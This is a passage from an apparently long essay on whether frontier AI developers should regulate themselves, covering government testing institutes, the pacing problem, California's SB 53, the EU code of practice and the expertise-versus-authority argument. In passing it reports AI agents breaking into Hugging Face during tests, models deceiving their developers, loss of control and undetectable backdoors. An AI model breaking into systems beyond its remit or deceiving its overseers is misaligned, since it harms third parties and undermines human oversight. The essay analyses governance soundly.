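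Nguyen and colleagues propose putting multi-year funding and model access in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include internal models that the company has not released. A legislature can go further and make access a legal duty, as the European Union has done. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

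These powers address the access problem for models on the European market. They help less with internal models, for which the EU mostly receives a general safety framework, as Kwon and Casper found. They also do not supply officials who know which documents to demand. The power to appoint outside experts helps fill this gap, but many of the best-qualified experts work for developers or recently did.

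### Knowledge that no one holds in one place

Some scholars think that a well-funded agency with full access would still know too little. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures and agencies "cannot possibly gather the vast, localized, dynamic information" that finely tuned rules require. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge a planner would need concerns particular circumstances of time and place. Such knowledge is spread over millions of people, and much of it never reaches anyone in authority. Dickinson considers the problem worse in AI, where regulators must guess how the technology will develop and write rules before it is clear what those rules need to address.

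This is a good argument against an agency that tries to decide how every hospital or law firm should use AI. It is much weaker against an agency that wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network, because a small team can test that by setting up a network and letting the model try.

Hayek's argument also applies to developers, who know no more than a government department about the circumstances in each hospital that uses their models. Dickinson doesn't want developers to write the rules. He would leave most disputes to judges applying the general law of negligence, contract and fraud, and he objects to new regulation partly because the largest technology companies would shape it. A reader could accept everything he says about the limits of official knowledge and still reject Schmidt's conclusion.

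### Britain's institute

Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves out the American loan and puts CAISI's annual budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year, about what IFP thinks CAISI needs.

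AISI tests the most powerful models before their release. It has no regulatory powers, so it depends on developers' cooperation. The best public evidence of its competence comes from those developers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, two of its most capable models, the companies published technical documents describing the models and their tests. Transformer found that both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI, but none discovered by CAISI, its American counterpart. The comparison is slightly unfair to CAISI, because companies choose what to put in such documents and CAISI may have found things it could not disclose. But the companies had little reason to credit AISI with discoveries it hadn't made, and AISI found these vulnerabilities even though the companies' own staff had been testing the same models.

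Some of AISI's expertise came from elsewhere in government. Britain has employed codebreakers for a century, so it already had some relevant expertise when AI models learned to hack. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, so its findings can reach the people who defend British networks.

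In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory to detect and track biological threats, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its pre-budget submission, so at least part of the industry wants better-informed officials. The budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit could investigate an attack like the one on Hugging Face without the developer's invitation if it had a legal right to the records.

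Britain's experience is hard to reconcile with a strong version of step 2. Britain is a medium-sized state whose companies do not lead the field, yet within about three years it had built AISI, and leading developers publish AISI's findings. This does not show that an institute like this can write good rules, because Britain has not asked AISI to write any.

### The American centre and the order of June 2026

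CAISI started with some of the same advantages. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. The centre announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release, and that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. It could also draw on experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health through a taskforce described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

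On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave the main role to agencies other than CAISI. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. They would also set the score at which a model became a "covered frontier model". Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the NSA would decide which models met the threshold, after consulting other agencies, and that the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, would help develop the tests. Under the voluntary scheme, developers could give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory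 licensing or preclearance, although some officials had earlier likened the scheme to a Food and Drug Administration for AI.

This order depends on government experts being able to measure what a model can do, so an administration that believed step 2 would have had little reason to sign it. The NSA is a sensible choice to test for hacking capabilities, since it may know more about hacking than any developer. But the tests cover only cyber capabilities, and outside scientists cannot check their quality because the tests are classified.

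Events that month showed how little influence a technical assessment can have. The government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners, then released it publicly after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

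Hassabis told Axios that the handling of Mythos and Fable had been "a bit of a wake-up call", and asked for a more "systematic" approach. Transformer's account suggests that the government had at least some of the relevant knowledge but no procedure that obliged anyone to use it. CAISI appears to have tested the model in question days before the freeze, and its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a struggle for influence among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have made little difference.

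The centre has since weakened further. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the removal to Burns's past work for Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Burns's replacement, Fall, resigned in July after about three months, without giving a reason. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent leader, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White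 House*, a White House official attributed the new reporting arrangement to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

The removal of Burns may hurt recruitment more than low pay does. If the government disqualifies candidates for having worked at a frontier developer, it rules out most of the people who could supply the expertise it lacks.

### Officials assigned to one company

Governments have faced similar gaps in knowledge in banking and nuclear power. In both industries some regulators practise continuous supervision, in which the state assigns officials to one company for years. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings, question staff and decide what to look into. They read regular reports and carry out a few deeper examinations each year.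 Nuclear inspectors have offices at the power plants, but many bank supervisors work from their agency's offices.

At an AI company, supervisors would want to see whatever evidence the company's own safety staff rely on, including records of what models did, the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, and test results from versions without safeguards. An annual report could give officials some of these facts, but over several years of contact they would also learn how the company makes decisions and which of its explanations to doubt. Supervision directly answers step 2 because it assumes that officials start out knowing less than the company and gives them the time and legal rights to catch up.

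Advocates of supervision recommend it only for some industries. Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would use it only where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, where the objective matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier developers meet all three conditions. Other advocates argue that a government can afford a dedicated team for each company only if there are few companies and an accident would be very expensive, both of which seem true of frontier AI.

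The main objection is regulatory capture. Officials who spend years inside one company may adopt its managers' views or hope to work there. Much of what they learn is confidential, so outsiders would struggle to notice if they became lenient. Banking regulators have remedies, such as moving supervisors to a different institution every few years and making them wait before they can take a job in the industry. But in AI, moving supervisors would remove people who had spent years learning one company's systems, and a waiting period would make these lower-paid jobs even harder to fill.

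Supervisors would also depend on companies to sort the evidence for them. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack already had more records than they could read, and a permanent team of 20 would face far more. Bank supervisors use agreed measures of risk, such as estimates of how much a bank could lose on a bad day, but no comparable measure exists for a frontier model. Advocates reply that this is a reason to prefer flexible judgement to fixed rules. They may be right, but it is difficult to hold supervisors to account for their judgement when nobody has agreed what a good result looks like.

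### Whether weak capacity is a cause or a result

A government's lack of technical expertise can result from its own policy choices, though defenders of self-regulation treat it as a fixed condition to which policy has to adapt. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff wrote detailed studies of scientific and technical questions for congressional committees. The Republican majority elected in 1994 wanted to cut Congress's own budget, and critics of the office considered it slow and thought that other bodies could do its work. Congress stopped funding it for these reasons, not because technology had become too difficult for public servants to understand, and it closed in 1995. When AI became an urgent subject a generation later, legislators had no office of that kind to consult.

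A government that lacks experts tends to keep lacking them. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who observes that agencies turn to experts in the regulated industry partly because they lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies themselves. The more an agency relies on the industry's experts, the weaker the case for hiring its own, and a later official can cite the agency's ignorance as a reason to leave the rules to industry. The US aviation regulator lost some of its expertise this way. CAISI is in a similar position, because an office whose assessments don't affect decisions will struggle to persuade Congress to triple its budget.

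The process doesn't explain everything. AISI has money and political support, but it still depends on developers for access to models. The gap in pay would exist even under a government eager to regulate. The words "in time" in step 2 also matter. IFP notes that the US government had more than a year's warning that models were close to being able to carry out large cyberattacks by themselves. When such models arrived, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting.

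Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects something similar to happen again. He told Transformer that little may change until an accident or a scare creates sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. If he is right, governments will keep acquiring expertise shortly after they first needed it. This delay is a drawback of relying on them, though Britain's record suggests they can avoid much of it by starting before an emergency.

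### What remains out of reach

A public body would still lack some knowledge even with a generous budget and full legal access. Nguyen and colleagues, who want a strong public role, write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Test results often come without any statement of their uncertainty, and a certificate may not describe a model that its developer changes soon after. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and would place only provisional confidence in early results. According to IFP, nobody yet knows how to test reliably for hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a secret trigger. Developers can't do these things reliably either. Nguyen and colleagues say that no institution has evaluated frontier models at scale.

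Developers do know how to train frontier models. A government could learn this first-hand only by training one itself, which would cost far more than any budget discussed here. Otherwise it has to hire people who have recently done the work, and their knowledge will become outdated as methods change. Officials would probably need the companies' help for years to write rules about training, even if they supervised the companies continuously.

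Governments outside the United States face a further difficulty that hiring cannot solve. Most of the companies that AISI needs to work with are American, and in June the US government showed that it could freeze the most capable models overnight with an export-control order. A similar order could leave a foreign institute without the models it most needs to test, even if its testers are excellent.

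## Whether law is too slow for AI

Step 3 claims that law changes too slowly to keep up with the models, so even well-informed officials would face this "pacing problem." The scholars who described the problem disagree about its causes, and most of their remedies would make public rules easier to change.

### Collingridge's dilemma and Marchant's gap

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it cheaply but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and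 used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol.

According to the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018), the Collingridge dilemma is in a sense another name for the pacing problem. But the early legislators in Collingridge's dilemma can't foresee a technology's effects, so passing laws faster would only let them act on bad guesses sooner. The pacing problem also affects legislators who know what to do but take too long to do it.

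Collingridge advised societies to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling show in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also wanted to reduce the influence of dogmatic experts. He thought that scientific experts tended to be too optimistic and serve the large organisations that commissioned their work. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe was also medical adviser to the company that sold the lead additive for petrol. It would be odd to cite Collingridge to support letting developers write the rules for their own models.

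Croy doubts that the advice is usable. Keeping a decision correctable costs money, and early in a technology's development nobody can estimate how much flexibility is worth paying for. When time is short, as in the race to the moon, he thinks a less flexible course can be equally reasonable, and people who fear losing an AI race to China could make the same argument. But Croy points out that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. Frontier AI seems to be in that middle stage, since developers can already name the dangers they test for but cannot say when a given model will pose them.

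The complaint about slow institutions comes mainly from Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar. In his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that technology was accelerating while law was, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures were often gridlocked, agencies struggled to revise their rules, and courts took years. As a result, some problems fell under obsolete rules and others had no meaningful oversight.

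Some of the delay comes from poor drafting. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the book in which the chapter appeared, includes an example from American air-pollution law. Congress tied the deadlines and duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. When the standard changed, the duties stopped making sense. This was foreseeable from the statute itself, and Congress could have avoided it by tying the duties to whatever standard was in force.

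One of Marchant's nine closing suggestions was self-regulation, which he also called cooperative regulation. Most of the others would make public institutions quicker or more alert, such as by speeding up rulemaking, creating specialised courts, setting expiry dates or requiring periodic reviews. Another contributor to the book, Brian Rappert, had worked on codes of conduct meant to keep biologists' research out of weapons. He found that such codes had tended to record what practitioners already did, though drafting them helped people notice new problems and agree on an agenda.

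### What "keeping up" means

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, thinks that people who complain that law is slow rarely explain what it would mean for law to keep up. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she points out that most new technology needs no new law. The law against murder, for example, applies whether the killer uses bare hands or an advanced device.

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she identified four problems that people tend to lump together, and all four arise with frontier AI:

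| Problem | An example from frontier AI |
|---|---|
| New conduct needs a law of its own | No older law obliges a developer to test a model for help with biological weapons |
| Existing law is unclear | A court may have to decide who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to |
| A rule covers too much or too little | A threshold of computing power misses a small but dangerous model |
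| A rule rests on a premise that is no longer true | A duty that begins at release assumes that a model does nothing important before then |

Self-regulation could help with some of these problems, because a company can start testing for a new danger before any law requires it. But self-regulation cannot settle who must compensate the victim of an AI agent, because the victim never agreed to the company's rules.

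Bennett Moses also examined the popular remedy of writing statutes in "technology-neutral" language so that they apply to future technologies. She concluded that no drafting technique can keep a law fair and effective as technology changes, and that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to do this over time.

### The case for soft law

Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer come closer to the position of the industry's defenders. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), they wrote that the traditional regulatory system was in its "twilight" and that informal governance, or soft law, was gradually replacing it. Soft law guides conduct through standards, codes and commitments that courts cannot enforce directly. In his summary for the American Action Forum, *What Policymakers Need to Know About Soft Law*, Hagemann lists self-driving cars, commercial drones and advanced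 medical technologies as fields where agencies had already come to depend on it.

Soft law is much broader than self-regulation. A list from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, includes industry standards and self-regulation as just one item. Others are informal consultations with government, codes that companies, officials and outside groups negotiate together, and "sandboxes", in which companies try something out under alternative regulatory arrangements. Hagemann and his co-authors expected soft law to become the norm "for better or worse" and proposed ways to restrain its greatest risks. So even the best-known argument for informal rules on grounds of speed leaves governments with plenty to do.

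Soft law also has a weak record of delivering what it promises. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* reports on research that tested soft-law programmes for AI against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism to ensure that they were carried out as promised. The researchers still prefer soft law to waiting for legislation, and they found that it works better when people see it as legitimate and when someone can enforce it indirectly. Cato hopes that the FTC might punish companies that break the White House accord. That would be indirect enforcement, and it would depend on the FTC being willing to use its hard legal powers.

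### How far a model can move while a legislature deliberates

A calculation shows why people find step 3 persuasive. Suppose the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. After *t* months, that length will have grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/4).

| Time before the rule changes | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (a quarterly revision) | 0.75 | about 1.7 times |
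| 12 months (a yearly revision) | 3 | 8 times |
| 18 months (a fairly quick statute) | 4.5 | about 23 times |
| 40 months (the EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force) | 10 | about 1,000 times |

At the assumed pace, if models could do one-hour tasks when legislators began drafting, they could do tasks of about 23 hours by the time a statute that took 18 months passed. If the rules were revised every quarter, task length would grow only from one hour to about an hour and forty minutes between revisions. Legislatures do not revise statutes every quarter, and probably should not. The last row applies the assumed pace to a period when progress may have been slower, so it illustrates the length of the process and is not a measurement.

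The calculation overstates the problem because it assumes that every rule contains a number that goes out of date as fast as the models change. Thresholds of computing power do. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how quickly events undermined that threshold. Much of the ability of OpenAI's next frontier model, o1, came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, and from the computing power it used while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, even though it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

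The same threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, models well behind the frontier will cross it, and regulators will have less time for the dangerous ones. Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the operations one model used to generate training data for another, or those used in a failed training run. A company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the answers that kept it below.

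Ramakrishnan and Ball, who has since worked for the White House science office and OpenAI, propose that the law should apply to companies according to something like their annual spending on AI research, rather than a threshold set by developers. Legislators would have to adjust the spending figure from time to time, but it wouldn't depend on how the next model works. Letting companies set the old threshold wouldn't fix it, even if they revised it every week, because it would still measure the wrong thing. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that nobody has yet found a property of models that works better as a trigger.

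Duties to report serious incidents, protections for employees who report dangers, and bans on lying to the regulator go out of date much more slowly, because they apply equally to a model that can work for an hour and one that can work for a month. But the definition of an incident can go out of date if its drafters imagined the wrong kind of accident. As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 counted a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it caused death or bodily injury. It also counted cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a developer in the same position could dispute whether it had to report anything. That gap has little to do with the speed of progress, and one amendment could close it.

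### Laws that leave the detail for later

Legislators who expect a technology to change can keep its details out of a statute. For example, they can impose a broad duty, such as taking reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and have an agency decide what it requires as models change. Since the agency can change its rules without a new statute, this should in principle answer step 3 completely.

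American agencies are often slow too. Dickinson describes how rulemaking has accumulated so many procedures and legal risks that agencies increasingly avoid it. They issue guidance or take informal action against companies instead, which is quicker but less open to public challenge. One possible shortcut that Marchant and Lyn Gaudet examined in Marchant and colleagues' book is direct final rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a rule that takes effect without the usual round of public comments. But a single adverse comment forces the agency to withdraw the rule, so the procedure suits minor corrections better than a new threshold for frontier models, which would quickly draw an objection.

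Expiry dates force legislators to revisit a law when they know more. Gaudet and Marchant thought them particularly suitable for new technologies, but noted that legislatures often renew expiring laws without much thought. Another danger is that a divided legislature will let a law lapse. If Congress passed an AI law with a five-year limit and then could not agree on a replacement, companies that opposed the law would only have to wait for it to expire.

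A legislature can also have each company work out the details itself. This is called management-based regulation, and the standard account is Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The regulator requires each company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan, instead of telling companies which methods to use or setting a result for them to achieve. Food safety law works this way in many countries. A processor identifies the steps at which food could become contaminated, decides how to control each one and keeps records for inspectors.

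Some scholars argue that a law that requires each company to write its own safety plan is most useful when companies differ too much for one method to suit them all and the regulator cannot easily measure the result. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, since developers' methods keep changing and nobody can count the catastrophes that a company has prevented. The legislature can leave that requirement unchanged for years while each company rewrites its plan for every new model.

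Management-based regulation uses the company's knowledge, in line with step 1, without making the company the final authority. The company will be tempted to write a plan that is easy to follow, so someone outside it has to be able to recognise a bad one. This approach therefore solves the problem of speed by relying more heavily on public expertise, which, according to step 2, governments cannot acquire.

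### California's law after its first year

California's SB 53 is the clearest American example of quick lawmaking on frontier models. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report shaped the new bill. He signed it in late September 2025, about a year after the veto, and it was to take effect in January 2026, Lawfare reported.

The legislature wrote the duties and left most of the technical content to the companies. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a safety framework. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests for catastrophic capabilities, uses outside assessors and takes account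 of national and international standards. The statute doesn't specify which tests to run or what score is too dangerous. Developers must also report certain safety incidents, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the law protects whistleblowers inside the companies.

Revisions under this law happen at different speeds. A company can change its framework whenever it likes and must update it at least once a year, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. If the change is material, the statute gives the company 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The California Department of Technology reviews the law every year and recommends updates, taking into account federal and international standards and the views of those affected (McGuireWoods, 2025). But only the legislature can adopt those updates. Earlier drafts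 would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, but the final version removed this power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The legislature therefore kept control of the computing threshold, the part of the law most likely to become outdated. It could have let an official keep the threshold current, but the official might then have extended the law to companies that legislators never meant to cover. The revenue test helps a little because it puts the heaviest duties on large companies, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, but it matters only for companies that have already crossed the computing threshold.

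Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). A company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once the company publishes it. For the smallest company that must publish a framework, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is trivial. Companies may care more about the publicity from a lawsuit than about the penalty.

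*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, is the most detailed assessment so far. It describes an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's, in which acting too early may entrench policies that do not work and waiting may expose the public to serious harm. Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a way out, because it lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use later.

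Singer and colleagues support the law, but they treat California as still at the beginning of implementation, with decisions to make about which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They want the state to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, the "trust but verify" approach has involved more trust than verification, which is consistent with Kwon and Casper's finding that SB 53 provides for no independent verification of what companies report about internal systems.

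A year is too short to show whether SB 53 has made any model safer. It does show that a statute can remain usable through a year of rapid progress if the parts that need to change are kept outside it. When models began to break into real systems in 2026, developers could add that danger to their frameworks without a new California law. But the state could not compel them to handle the danger well, and Singer and colleagues do not want regulation to stop at SB 53.

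### Europe's code of practice

The European Union had more trouble with timing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and designed it around particular uses of AI, such as school admissions. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents*. AI agents came into widespread use only after the Act entered into force in August 2024.

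Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act fits agents badly. The Act's drafters assumed that a system's risks would stay fairly stable in use and that regulators could neatly divide responsibility between the company that made a model and the companies that built on it. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones, which carry most of its obligations. This is roughly the pacing problem Marchant described. Nobody in 2021 had a reliable description of the agents of 2026, so the Act's defenders cannot blame the problem on ignorant officials alone.

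The rules for general-purpose models have aged better, partly because the Act leaves much of their detail to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, who wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Developers commented on the drafts, alongside academics, civil society groups and others, but did not have the final say. Under the code's safety and security chapter, the developers of the most capable models write their own safety frameworks and report to the AI Office, so the European system also contains a good deal of management-based regulation.

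Gardhouse and colleagues' comparison of the Act and the code helps show where to put detail. The Act contains relatively little about the malicious misuse of agents, whereas the code calls for extensive measures against misuse and for strong cybersecurity. Experts drafted the code more than three years after the Commission's proposal and knew much more about the models. They could use that knowledge without reopening the Act.

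Signing the code, which explains duties under the Act, is voluntary. A developer that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand evidence and impose fines. Independent experts wrote the detailed guidance and a public body can enforce the underlying law, which is close to the opposite of what Schmidt proposed.

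### Whether private rule-writers are faster

The EU left the technical details for high-risk systems to private bodies. The Act requires, in general terms, that these systems be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. Harmonised standards are supposed to translate these requirements into technical specifications. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

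Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. Their members are national standards bodies, and company employees do much of the drafting in committee. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for the AI standards by the end of April 2025. The full set was still unfinished in November 2025, when the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. The Council of the EU gave the postponement its final approval in June 2026. The duties for listed uses, such as education and the administration of justice, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

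The delay had other causes besides the missing standards. European companies had lobbied for a pause, and some national governments were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission gave the standards committees their instructions more than a year before the Act was final, and the committees had to reach agreement across many countries on questions that researchers have not settled. Even so, a private process meant to make the law workable helped delay it by a year or more. The delay benefited companies that would have faced the duties. That is an awkward incentive for an industry that supplies so many of the drafters, although there is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose.

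Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act gives companies so much discretion, and industry so large a part in setting standards, that its constraints on agents could weaken. The EU could therefore wait years for industry-led standards that turn out to be lax.

The experts whom the AI Office appointed wrote the code in less than a year, while the private committees had not finished the standards after two and a half years. The comparison is imperfect, because the code applies to a handful of developers and the standards to thousands of products. The most likely explanation for the difference is the number of parties that have to agree. A single company can strengthen or weaken its safety policy as soon as its managers decide to. A committee of competing companies has to bargain, and an industry body under public supervision usually needs an agency's approval as well. A small group of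 appointed experts can work quickly whether a government or an industry appoints it.

A company can write a policy faster than Congress can pass a law, as defenders of self-regulation often point out, but the policy binds only that company. Companies lose much of this speed advantage when they try to write a rule that binds them all.

### The case for waiting

Dickinson would object that the replies above all accept too quickly that AI needs its own rules. He traces a pattern from the printing press to comic books and lifts, in which people greet a technology with wonder, then become frightened and demand a law. These laws can fix an early design in place, discourage experiments and protect established companies. He thinks that fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and that changes in the law should be rare, modest and general. Bennett Moses makes a similar point about murder, but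 Dickinson draws a stronger conclusion from it.

He has some good recent examples. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its threshold would have missed o1-mini almost immediately. The EU spent more than three years on a law that fits AI agents poorly, then had to postpone some of its main duties before they applied. Meanwhile, companies had been preparing for requirements whose technical meaning nobody had settled. A legislature that waited would at least have avoided these mistakes and the work of writing the laws.

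His argument is weaker for the dangers that make frontier models unusual. A court applying negligence law normally acts after someone has been harmed, and Marchant counted the courts among the slow institutions. Compensation works for many accidents, but a company could not pay for the damage from an epidemic that its model had helped to start. The threat of a lawsuit encourages care beforehand, but less so when the worst possible harm far exceeds the company's assets, because the company cannot lose more than it has.

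The general law also produces little information before an accident. A court can order a company to hand over documents once somebody has sued, but a potential victim does not know which unreleased models a company is running or what they did in last week's tests. Dickinson objects that legislators have to guess where a technology is going. They have to guess less if a law mainly requires disclosure, and courts and later legislators can use the disclosed information. Such a law can be modest in Dickinson's sense, since it does not regulate how models are designed.

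Early disclosure rules also have drawbacks. They may define a reportable incident wrongly, companies may spend time on reports that nobody reads, and large developers can afford to comply more easily than newcomers. These are reasons to keep the first law short and review it often, and they apply equally if large developers write the definition.

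## Whether knowing more gives developers a claim to decide

The argument depends on step 4, the claim that those who know best should write the rules. Without it, the first three steps would not show that developers should write them, even if developers knew more than officials could ever learn and the law could never catch up. The argument's defenders rarely argue for step 4, perhaps because it sounds like common sense, much like letting doctors decide how to set a broken leg.

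### From expertise to authority

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that doctors should make medical decisions, but says their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon who knows which operation a stranger needs may not perform it against his will. Most citizens never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis, and people are tempted to ground it in expertise. Estlund replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

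He uses "authority" to mean the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. A safety engineer at OpenAI may know which test every laboratory ought to run. Her knowledge gives Google a good reason to run the test, but it does not oblige Google to obey her.

Consent gives developers some authority. A customer who accepts a company's terms of use agrees to its rules for using its models. But the rules at issue here mostly protect people who have no such agreement with the developer. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

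Estlund thinks a justification for political power has to be acceptable to a wide range of people, excluding those with crazy or vicious views. If knowing the truth were enough to confer authority, he argues, whichever church had the true doctrine would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people with sensible reasons to doubt it. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he added that a group of experts may share other traits that distort its judgement, and that citizens can reasonably worry about such traits even if nobody has proved they exist. Citizens could have this worry about AI developers, since most of them have a financial stake in AI and chose their careers because they thought it worth building.

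In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan objected that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test came close to a circular defence of democracy. He has a point, because somebody must decide which doubters count as reasonable. But the case against step 4 needs very little of Estlund's theory. Anthropic's leaders are among those who doubt that OpenAI knows best, and OpenAI's leaders are among those who doubt the same of Anthropic. The principle that experts should decide does not settle which experts, and the companies' views on regulation differ.

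Estlund also thinks knowledge matters. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. People would have little reason to respect verdicts decided by coin toss. Similarly, a legislature that wrote AI rules without consulting anyone who understood the models would weaken its claim to obedience. His argument therefore supports rules made by public institutions with expert advice.

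Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, offers a more promising defence of step 4. On his account, authority exists to serve the people under it. An authority has a legitimate claim on someone if following its directives would help her act on her own reasons better than deciding for herself would. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, gives the example of a flight attendant who directs passengers out of an aircraft in an emergency. The attendant has authority only if he knows what he is doing, so shouting random instructions that happened to work would not give him authority.

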